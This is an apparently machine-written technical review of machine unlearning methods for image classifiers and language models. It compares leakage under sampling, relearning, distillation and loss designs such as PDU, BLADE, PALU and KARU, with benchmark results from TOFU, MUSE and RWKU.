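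Hsu and colleagues also argue that such disagreements are inevitable, even between networks with a formal guarantee of similarity. But their lower bound on the probability of a disagreement includes the factor 2δ ÷ (1 − e^(−ε)), where ε and δ measure how much the two networks' distributions may differ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this factor is about 0.00003, so the guaranteed probability is at most about 3 in 100,000. The theorem also assumes that the networks agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. The experiments are better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

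The 11 methods compared did not include maximum-entropy or random-label unlearning, but the definition of r suggests how they would score. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the forget set was half the images of one class, and the retrained network classified 90.53% of them correctly. A network with uniform outputs would get about 10% right, so its r would be roughly 0.11. A network that always gave wrong labels would have an r of zero.

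Hsu and colleagues consider values below one more tolerable, because the network can no longer recognise the images. For privacy, however, a very low value is another case of the Streisand effect. Gradient ascent, which they note can be seen as a form of training on random labels, produced values below one even on unaltered images, and the resulting model classified only 38.63% of the forget set correctly.

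### One leak in many answers

A language model can seem to have forgotten a fact because most tests use *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token. Deployed systems usually sample instead, so a token with a 5% probability still appears about one time in twenty.

This matters for maximum-entropy unlearning because training can stop when the outputs are only partly flat. Suppose the model should forget that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a civil engineer. Training has lowered the probability of "civil" to 5%, while another word has 6%. Greedy decoding always picks the other word, so a test would find no leak. But if sampling picks "civil", the model may still follow it with "engineer" 90% of the time. Each answer then has a 4.5% chance of containing the secret, and the chance that at least one of k answers contains it is

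1 − (1 − 0.045)^k

The table compares this with two other outputs, treating each word as one token.

| Model's output where the answer begins | Chance of a leak in one answer | Chance of a leak in 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partly flat: 5% for "civil", then 90% for "engineer" | 4.5% | 95% |
| Uniform over 32,000 tokens at both positions | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 16 million |
| Concentrated on a different answer: 0.01% for "civil", then 90% for "engineer" | 0.009% | 0.6% |

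A completely uniform distribution is therefore very safe in this respect, but one that is only partly uniform is not. For example, Garber and Tirer got a garbled sentence that still contained "Seoul, South Korea" from a model trained toward uniform outputs.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) tested for such leaks by sampling up to 1,024 answers to each question. When each answer was judged only as leaking or not, it used a standard binomial bound to calculate an upper limit on the leak probability at 99% confidence. Even if none of 1,024 answers leaks, the limit is 0.45%, so a sampling test can't prove that a model never leaks.

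Of the models they tested, the closest to random-label unlearning was Eldan and Russinovich's, which had learned generic substitutes for the Harry Potter books. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten the books, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%. A limit that high requires about 80 leaking answers in 1,024 samples. They counted any answer containing a relevant keyword as a leak, so some of these could be lucky guesses.

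Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, focus on the worst of several answers. Each answer gets a score S between zero and one for how much it reveals, and

leak@k = the expected value of the highest score among k sampled answers

If the score can only be zero or one, this is the chance of at least one leak. It is possible to estimate it from a larger sample of n answers, c of which leak:

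1 − (number of ways to choose k answers from the n − c safe ones) ÷ (number of ways to choose k answers from all n)

Four leaks in 200 answers imply an estimated 79% chance of at least one leak in 64 answers. An estimate from all 200 answers is steadier than one from generating 64 and checking the worst.

On TOFU, on a set of news articles and on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, leak@k rose sharply with k in almost every setting. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the rise with the curve

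L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁) × k^(−γ)

where L₁ is the leakage in a single answer and γ sets how fast it grows. With L₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, leakage would reach 42% after 128 answers. For any one question with yes-or-no scores, the chance of avoiding a leak falls exponentially as k rises. The average over many questions can fall more slowly, because some of them almost never leak.

The ranking of the methods was mostly the same under sampling as under greedy decoding, so greedy tests can still show which of two methods forgets more, even though they overstate how safe both are.

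One example shows why leakage should be measured against a baseline. A news article reported that bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, would become route 669. Three unlearned models wrote unrelated text under greedy decoding but gave the number 669 in the worst of 64 sampled answers. So did the retrained model, which had never seen the article. A number close to 666 is a reasonable guess, and a model can make it with enough attempts. A leak counts against an unlearning method only if it happens more often than in the retrained model.

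To reduce leakage, Reisizadeh and colleagues sample answers during training and add the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU, this brought leakage close to zero even with 128 answers per question.

### Lowering entropy instead of raising it

Scholten and colleagues respond to sampling leaks by pushing entropy in the opposite direction from maximum-entropy unlearning. Their loss is

L = (an existing unlearning loss) + λ_f × (entropy on the forget set) + λ_r × (entropy on the retain set)

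with λ_f positive and λ_r slightly negative. Training therefore makes the model more certain of its answers to the forget questions, while the last term preserves variety elsewhere. They used NPO, the slowed form of gradient ascent, as the unlearning loss.

Both approaches can prevent leaks because a secret is safe if its probability is tiny, whether the rest of the probability is spread over the whole vocabulary or concentrated on another answer. The advantage of lowering entropy is that the model can still write an ordinary sentence, but that sentence may be confidently false.

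Lowering entropy is safe only after the unlearning loss has pushed the secret's probability down. A small step that lowers the entropy H raises the logit of every token whose probability is above e^(−H). If H is 4, that threshold is 1.8%. In the earlier example, "civil" has a probability of 5%, so the step would raise the logits of both "civil" and the 6% alternative.

In the TOFU experiments on Phi-1.5, a small language model, increasing λ_f reduced variation in the answers to forget questions towards zero, with little effect on utility. The table shows model utility without the entropy terms and with λ_f = 1 and λ_r = 0.

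| Share of authors forgotten | NPO alone | NPO with entropy lowered on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.499 | 0.492 |
| 5% | 0.503 | 0.469 |
| 10% | 0.503 | 0.492 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this method makes the model more deterministic, when good unlearning should keep the answers varied and exclude only the sensitive tokens. The objection is weaker for questions outside the forget set. Scholten and colleagues found that answers about real authors and world facts were more varied with a negative λ_r than with NPO alone.

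The method may also create a Streisand effect. Scholten and colleagues add a rule that switches to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence in an answer exceeds 0.9. They chose this threshold because the models' average confidence had stayed well below it during training. If confidence exceeds the threshold only on the forgotten questions, an outsider who can see the probabilities could identify those questions the same way.

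### Changed outputs and remaining knowledge

A model may still hold knowledge in its weights even if its outputs never reveal it. Setting a classifier's last layer to zero, for example, makes every output uniform but leaves the features in the earlier layers unchanged. The maximum-entropy and random-label losses depend only on the outputs, so once the outputs reach the target, erasing those features doesn't lower the loss any further.

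Relearning tests for this by measuring how quickly a model recovers with a little more training. Hsu and colleagues counted the passes through the forget set that each CIFAR-10 network needed to bring its loss on those images back to within 5% of the original network's. The table includes SCRUB, which trains a network to copy the original on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set.

| Method | Forget images classified correctly | Passes needed to relearn |
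|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 90.53% | 17.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.63% | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 86.00% | 1.0 |
| SCRUB | 87.55% | More than 30 |

Gradient ascent produced a network with far lower accuracy on the forgotten data than the retrained network, but it relearned that data much faster. Combining gradient ascent with retain data brought accuracy close to the retrained network's, but the resulting network also relearned the forgotten data in one pass. SCRUB was unusual because its network resisted relearning more than the retrained one, so it didn't behave as if it had never seen the data either.

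Deeb and Roger (2024) ran a stricter test on language models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* One of the methods they tested was a random-label method, which trains the model on randomly chosen incorrect answers. After unlearning, they trained the model further and scored it only on facts that were not in that training and could not be inferred from it, so any improvement had to come from knowledge still in the weights. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

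Facts a model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning were harder to recover. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that tests on such facts may overestimate how well unlearning works. TOFU is a test of this kind, because the model learns about its invented authors through fine-tuning. A method that removes these facts thoroughly may do much worse at removing knowledge the model picked up from many documents during its original training.

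Lee and colleagues' *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* found that models unlearned with the maximum-entropy method regained the removed abilities with a little further training. This happened even in an idealised experiment that trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted data. The two models ended up giving nearly the same outputs, but the imitator relearned much faster. The choice of target therefore can't be the whole problem, since even training on the outputs of a model that had never seen the data didn't remove the knowledge.

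The speed of relearning matters most when other people can train the model, for example because its weights are public. If a company keeps the weights private and gives users only the model's answers, they can't retrain it, and leaks through sampling are the more immediate concern. The company could still bring back some of the knowledge by accident when it later fine-tunes the model.

### Distilling into a fresh network

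Lee and colleagues' remedy is *distillation*, which trains a new network to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. The new network starts from random weights and learns only from those outputs, so it does not acquire knowledge that remains in the old weights but never affects the outputs. The distilled models relearned the removed abilities much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied.

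The result of distillation depends on how well the unlearning worked. Distillation usually trains the new network on the full set of probabilities, not just the most likely token, so if the unlearned model still gives "civil" a probability of 5%, the new network can learn that. It can also copy any damage to the retained abilities and, if the training text includes questions from the forget set, the conspicuous flat answers.

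The main drawback is the computation that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Lee and colleagues reduce this computation by starting from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights, instead of from entirely random weights. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to restore the useful abilities.

At its strongest setting, this method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as that retraining, which is far more than a brief unlearning run uses. The larger saving may be in sorting the data, since only 0.01% of the original training data had to be labelled for whether it contained the unwanted knowledge. That could make the method practical where retraining isn't, for someone who can't search an entire training corpus for every passage on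 a topic. It would be much harder to justify for a company that has to honour a separate deletion request every day.

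## Changes to the objectives that reduce the damage

Distillation takes a lot of computation and copies any damage that unlearning has already done. Changing the loss takes less computation and can prevent some of the damage. Researchers have tried limiting the loss on retained data, stopping the flattening early, flattening fewer tokens, choosing a less extreme target, and reducing the effect of random labels.

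### A limit on the retain loss

Most unlearning methods add the forget loss and the retain loss with fixed weights. If forgetting has too much weight, the total can keep falling while the retained answers get worse. Entesari and colleagues instead minimise the forget loss subject to a limit:

retain loss ≤ ε, where ε = (1 + α) × (retain loss before unlearning)

If the retain loss starts at 0.20 and α is 0.5, the limit is 0.30. A multiplier λ enforces it. Each training step lowers

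forget loss + λ × (retain loss − ε)

and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (retain loss − ε))

With η = 5 and ε = 0.3, a retain loss of 0.5 raises λ by 1.0, so the next step gives the retain data more weight. A retain loss of 0.2 lowers λ by 0.5. If the loss stays below ε, λ falls to zero and training optimizes only the forgetting objective. λ stays fixed during the first few passes.

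The limit on retain loss is weaker than it sounds, because the proof that this procedure solves the original problem requires both losses to be convex. A neural network's losses aren't convex in its weights. The limit also applies only to the average loss. If close neighbours of the forget set make up 5% of the retain set, the loss on those neighbours can rise from 0.2 to 2.2 while the average rises only from 0.2 to 0.3. For a single token, a rise from 0.2 to 2.2 means its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.11.

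The method, which they call primal-dual unlearning (PDU), also has a new forget loss. At each token position of the answer, it is

(highest logit − average logit)²

This is zero only when all the logits are equal. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gap between the highest and average logits, δ, limits the highest probability:

highest probability ≤ 1 ÷ [1 + (V − 1) × exp(−Vδ/(V − 1))]

For a vocabulary of V = 32,000 tokens, a gap of 10 allows a probability of up to 41%, a gap of 5 up to 0.46%, and a gap of 1 up to 0.0085%.

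The gradient on the top logit is about 2δ, so it reaches zero when the logits are equal, although they describe it as non-vanishing. On nearly flat outputs, it is still far larger than the gradient of uniform cross-entropy. When the top logit is 1 above the others, and the others are equal, it is about 37,000 times as large. This speeds up the end of training, but the loss also keeps producing large gradients on tokens the model has effectively forgotten.

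The table shows model utility after forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, with gradient difference (gradient ascent plus a retain loss) for comparison.

| Model | Before unlearning | Retrained | Gradient difference | PDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.434 | 0.602 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.660 | 0.645 | 0.529 | 0.680 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.626 | 0.725 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.638 | 0.642 | 0.461 | 0.602 |

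PDU's utility was higher than the original model's in three of the four cases, possibly because of the further training on the retain data. Higher utility doesn't always mean better answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, utility rose by almost 0.1, but the retained answers' score from a language model judge fell from 9.64 to 9.28 out of 10.

We can't tell whether these results come from the limit or the new forget loss, because Entesari and colleagues didn't compare PDU with uniform cross-entropy or with the same flattening loss at a fixed weight. They also gave every competing method the same fixed weight of 1, although the best weight could differ between methods.

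PDU was less successful on MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether models can forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. On the news articles, Llama-2-7B's score for retained knowledge fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest score among the five unlearning methods tested. For the larger Llama-2-13B, the score rose from 0.430 to 0.452. Limiting the retain loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will still answer questions about retained knowledge well.

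In later tests, PDU's results depended heavily on the settings. With Llama-2-7B as the model and the Harry Potter books as the forget set, PDU scored 0.37 for retained knowledge in *BLADE* but only 0.07 in the tests by Zhai and colleagues, who report 0.69 for the original model. In *BLADE*, PDU's retain loss also swung repeatedly above and below the limit during training.

PDU's performance collapsed when requests were larger or repeated. On the news articles, *BLADE* measures forgetting and retention together with a harmonic mean, which is close to zero if either fails. PDU scored 0.577 with the standard forget set, the best of any method in the comparison, but 0.005 with a forget set four times as large and about 0.02 after two requests in a row.

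### Stopping when a token is flat enough

*BLADE* gives each token a finishing point by changing the entropy loss to

max(0, τ log V − H)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction and τ is 0.7. Once the entropy reaches 70% of its maximum, both the loss and its gradient are zero, so that token no longer affects the weights. If its entropy falls again, the loss switches back on.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, log V is 10.37 and the threshold is 7.26, which is the entropy of a uniform choice among about 1,424 tokens. The model's predictions can therefore be far from uniform and still be too uncertain to produce a sensible answer.

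The threshold doesn't directly limit the probability of the secret. A model could give the memorised token a probability of 36%, spread the rest evenly over the other 31,999 tokens, and still have an entropy of about 7.26. The token would then count as forgotten under the loss, although sampling would produce it more than a third of the time. This is an extreme case, and the forgotten TOFU answers had measured probabilities of 0.015 or less for Llama-3.2-1B. But an engineer should check the probability of the answer as well as the entropy.

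The method also protects retained knowledge in three other ways:

- Before each forgetting step, it takes three training steps on retain data alone.
- It limits the retain loss with a multiplier that rises quickly when the loss exceeds the limit and falls ten times more slowly when the loss is below it.
- It trains only LoRA adapters, the small added matrices, which contain about 0.2% as many parameters as a seven-billion-parameter model.

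*BLADE* removes or changes these parts one at a time in experiments on unlearning the Harry Potter books. Each row in the table is a single run.

| Version | Knowledge retained | Knowledge of the forget set | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.823 |
| No entropy threshold (τ = 1) | 0.604 | 0.161 | 0.780 |
| No separate retain steps | 0.631 | 0.072 | 0.819 |
| All weights trainable | 0.306 | 0.002 | 0.459 |
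| No retain loss in the forgetting step | 0.092 | 0.000 | 0.233 |
| PDU's forget loss | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The entropy threshold raised retained knowledge by 0.054 and also improved forgetting. Some of that gain may be chance, since the full method averaged 0.638 over five runs. Restricting training to the adapters made a difference of 0.352, and including the retain loss in the forgetting step made one of 0.566. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from protecting retained knowledge.

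The run without the multiplier had no retain loss in the forgetting step, so it shows only that the step needed some protection, not that an adjustable multiplier is better than a fixed weight. A fairer test would compare the multiplier with a retain loss whose weight is held constant.

PDU's forget loss failed here, but it doesn't always destroy the model, since PDU itself kept some of the retained knowledge on the same task. Its gradients are much larger than those of the entropy loss, so it may need different learning rates.

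On TOFU, the full method sometimes forgot more than PDU but did not preserve utility better. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained to forget 1% of the authors, the probability of the forgotten answers was 0.002 with the entropy threshold and 0.186 with PDU, and utility was nearly the same, at 0.599 and 0.602. For the 3B model and a 10% forget set, PDU had higher utility, at 0.680 compared with 0.647.

The clearest advantage was stability. On the news articles, the combined score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 as the forget set grew to four times its original size and through four successive unlearning requests. However, forgetting was incomplete, as the model scored 0.545 on questions about the articles it should have forgotten, compared with 0.324 for a retrained model.

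*BLADE* suggests that this task is hard because the forget and retain sets, which both come from the BBC, are so similar. On a standard measure of word-frequency similarity, with a maximum of 1, the two sets score 0.957 for the news articles and 0.391 for the books. When the articles share this much vocabulary, changing how the model handles the forget set is more likely to affect the retain set.

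The forgotten knowledge can also return. One pass of further training on the forget set reduced the combined TOFU score by 69% on average, compared with 61% for PDU. That training teaches the forgotten answers again, so the score of a model retrained without the forget set would fall too. Without a figure for that model, the test can't show how much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

The method uses less memory than PDU but takes longer. With the 1B model, forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors took 12.8 minutes and used 12.2 gigabytes, compared with 2.0 minutes and 20.9 gigabytes for PDU. The method also needs tuning. The limit on the retain loss was 0.85 times its initial average for TOFU but 3.2 times for MUSE, which allowed the loss to more than triple.

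### Flattening only part of an answer

Zhai and colleagues try to limit the damage to common words by flattening only the start of each sensitive phrase. Their method, PALU, has four steps:

1. A language model marks the parts of each answer that contain sensitive information.
2. At the first three tokens of each marked part, the method selects the 5,000 tokens with the highest logits in the original model.
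3. Training moves those 5,000 logits towards a common value c, by minimising the average of (zᵢ − c)².
4. At the unmarked tokens, training keeps the predictions close to the original model's with a KL divergence loss. The remaining tokens of each marked part have no loss.

The idea is that a model can't easily continue a name it hasn't started. In TOFU's 5% forget set, only about 27.5% of the answer tokens are sensitive, and most names and other sensitive terms are two to six tokens long.

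The table compares PALU with PDU and with targeted preference optimization (TPO), which also selects sensitive tokens but lowers their scores instead of flattening the alternatives.

| Method | Llama-2-7B utility | Llama-2-7B forget quality | Llama-3.1-8B utility | Llama-3.1-8B forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.627 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| PDU | 0.511 | 0.002 | 0.571 | 0.523 |
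| TPO | 0.586 | 0.628 | 0.592 | 0.722 |
| PALU | 0.624 | 0.713 | 0.616 | 0.924 |

PALU came closest to the retrained model's utility in both cases. Selecting the right tokens doesn't seem to be the only reason, because TPO does that too. Flattening fewer tokens doesn't explain much of PALU's advantage over PDU either, because Llama-2-7B's utility was still 0.609 when Zhai and colleagues flattened the whole of each sensitive part instead of its first three tokens. Flattening three randomly chosen tokens gave a utility of 0.603 but a forget quality of only 0.11, so the choice of tokens mattered more for forgetting than for utility.

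Their results for Llama-2-13B also give little support to the claim that flattening the full vocabulary is what damages utility:

| Logits flattened at each position | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 0.570 | 0.252 |
| Top 5,000 | 0.572 | 0.503 |
| Top 10,000 | 0.587 | 0.503 |
| All | 0.585 | 0.392 |

Utility was slightly higher with the full vocabulary than with the top 5,000 logits, but the results are single figures without a measure of spread.

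The loss averages over K logits, so changing K also changes the gradient on each one, which is (2/K) × (zᵢ − c). With K = 1, the gradient on the memorised token's logit is 5,000 times as large as with K = 5,000. This could explain why flattening only the top logit reduced utility almost to zero. The paper's explanation is that probability moved to synonyms, but that would explain poor forgetting better than lost utility.

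None of the experiments removes the KL loss on the unmarked tokens. This loss is an obvious candidate to explain the remaining improvement, since it directly trains the model to keep predicting common words as before. The loss also requires comparing full-vocabulary predictions at most positions in the answer, which limits how much computation the method saves.

PALU needs labels that ordinary flattening doesn't. Zhai and colleagues checked the automatic labels by hand, found that more than 98% were correct, and fixed the errors. Checking and fixing labels this way would be harder for a large collection of real documents. Some TOFU answers have nothing to label, such as a statement that no information is available about an author's next book.

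### Real knowledge and its neighbours

PALU did more damage in a later test on real knowledge. *What Should LLMs Forget* compares methods on RWKU, a benchmark of facts that models learned in their original training. The benchmark uses direct questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, and prompts designed to draw out forgotten answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PALU reduced the forget score from 76.9 to 38.0, but the score on neighbouring facts also fell from 87.6 to 76.6. The model's score on a reasoning test fell from 40.5 to 35.6, the lowest of any method in the comparison.

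The paper's own method, KARU, raises entropy only at tokens that express the facts to be forgotten, such as "Carrie" in an answer about Stephen King's first published novel. It finds these tokens in the forget set with a name recogniser. The flattening loss is minus the sum of the entropy H at those positions, with H calculated from only the most probable tokens to save memory.

KARU starts with a model already trained to refuse the forget questions. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes rewarded tokens more likely. On forget questions, a token that reveals the fact gets a reward of −1 and a token in a refusal gets +1. The signs are reversed on retained questions. An earlier method, RULE, gives one reward to the entire answer, so harmless words get the same reward as the words that reveal the fact.

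The table shows the results of adding each part of KARU to RULE. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms. Lower forget scores and higher retain scores are better.

| Version | PPO forget | PPO retain | GRPO forget | GRPO retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULE | 30.3 | 61.4 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| With token rewards | 27.7 | 63.9 | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| With flattening as well | 24.0 | 61.6 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
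| With neighbour sampling as well | 23.7 | 67.7 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Flattening improved forgetting but lowered the retain score by 2.3 points with PPO and 5.1 with GRPO, even though it affected only the tokens that carry the facts. Neighbour sampling then raised the retain score by about six points in both cases, with almost no effect on forgetting. These results are good evidence that selecting tokens doesn't prevent harm to related knowledge, and that better use of retain data can repair much of that harm.

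Neighbour sampling works by ranking the retain examples according to how similar the model's internal representations of them are to those of the forget set. An example's chance of selection is proportional to

1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank ÷ m)

where m is the number of neighbours that get extra weight. Take 1,000 retain examples with m = 200 and β = 2. The closest example has a weight of 2.99, the hundredth has a weight of 2, and everything from the two-hundredth onwards has a weight of 1. The closest fifth of the retain set then supplies a third of the training examples.

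The ranking needs only one pass through the retain set, because it barely changed during training in a check on part of RWKU. The procedure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so an engineer could use it with an ordinary maximum-entropy loss. It also deals with a weakness of limits on the average retain loss by giving close neighbours more weight in the average. But it can't protect a neighbour that is missing from the retain set and unlike anything in it.

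The final retain scores were still about 16 to 20 points below the original model's 87.6. KARU also misses whatever its name recogniser misses. A name recogniser is a reasonable way to find "Carrie", but it would be much less useful for finding a method, an argument or a chemical procedure described in ordinary words.

Yuan and colleagues' answer-preservation loss also improved neighbour utility by changing the retain side of training, although they designed it for refusals. These results make it hard to attribute higher utility to a new forget loss unless researchers test the old and new losses with the same retain protection.

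### Targets closer to unseen data

Uniform outputs are more uncertain than a normal model's predictions about something it hasn't seen. Zhai and colleagues found a uniform target too strict, and got the best balance by setting the common logit c to the average of all the model's current logits.

This target isn't necessarily milder for the secret, though. If training reduces the loss to zero, each of the top 5,000 logits equals the average logit. The average of exp(z) over the vocabulary is at least exp(average z), so each of those tokens then has a probability of at most 1 in 32,000. Together they have at most 16% of the probability, so at that position the model would mostly produce previously implausible tokens, which the original model ranked below 5,000th. Training may stop before this point, and a KL loss keeps most of the answer normal.

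Membership-inference results show that PALU made the secret unusually unlikely. One test measures how often the model assigns a higher likelihood to a forgotten example than to a held-out one. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened 36% of the time after retraining and 14% after PALU. An attacker who knew about the unlearning could guess that the less likely example was the forgotten one, and would be right for about 86% of pairs.

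*What Should LLMs Forget* measured an entropy level for made-up facts, but its flattening loss has no term that stops it at that level. Using that level as the threshold, as *BLADE* uses 70% of the maximum, would match the model's behavior on made-up facts more closely. The right level might differ between questions. A model that has never heard of an author could still guess fairly confidently what language she writes in, but not her date of birth.

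For image classifiers, LoTUS (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) uses a smoothed version of the original network's predictions on the forget set as its target, and bases the amount of smoothing on the network's accuracy on unseen images. If the network classifies 100% of the forget images and 94% of unseen images correctly, accuracy on the forget set needs to fall by about six points, whereas a uniform target could reduce it by 90.

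This method suits removing scattered examples but not a whole class. A network that has learned about cats also recognises unseen cats, so its accuracy on them is the wrong target when the aim is a network that never learned the class. The method also needs unseen images that resemble the training data. So does Khosrowshahli and colleagues' version of the uniform target, which averages outputs over held-out data.

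### Random labels with less effect on the network

Random-label training can change every weight in a network. SalUn (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first computes the gradient of the forget loss for each weight in the original network. It then trains on random labels but updates only the weights with the largest gradients, typically half of them:

new weights = original weights + mask × change

The mask is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for the others.

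The mask helps mostly with unrelated images, because close neighbours depend on the same weights as the forget set. For example, consider a linear classifier where the forget photograph has the features (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and the mask allows changes only to the weights for the first two. A retained photograph with features (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7) has a similarity of 0.28 to the forget photograph. With the mask, only 0.14 of this counts, so a training step does half as much damage. For a closer neighbour with features (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), the similarity falls only from 0.64 to 0.56.

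Independent tests show that SalUn can work well, but they don't isolate the effect of its mask. In CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues, SalUn nearly matched retraining, but they didn't test a plain random-label method for comparison. Khosrowshahli and colleagues found a higher average accuracy for SalUn than for plain random labels, but they tested the plain method at a higher maximum learning rate. A fair test would use the same learning rates and retain data for both methods.

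The mask leaves the labels themselves as noisy as before. Smoothed labels reduce that noise by replacing a single label y with

(1 − s) × (all the weight on y) + s × (uniform weights)

where s lies between 0 and 1. If the program redraws y on every pass, the average gradient stays the same, but the noise from the draw falls from 1 − 1/K to (1 − s)² × (1 − 1/K). With ten classes and s = 0.5, it falls from 0.9 to 0.225. At s = 1 the noise disappears and the method becomes maximum-entropy unlearning with uniform cross-entropy.

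Smoothing also helps if the program draws each label only once. With ten classes and s = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the network gives the drawn label a probability of 0.55 and each other class 0.05. The network can still learn a wrong answer, but raising that answer's probability above 0.55 increases the loss.

UGradSL, from *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), instead combines smoothed labels with gradient ascent. The noise calculation doesn't apply to it, because it doesn't draw labels at random. Even with smoothing, the loss can grow without limit as the probability of the true label approaches zero, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and the engineer has to rely on retain data and on stopping in time.
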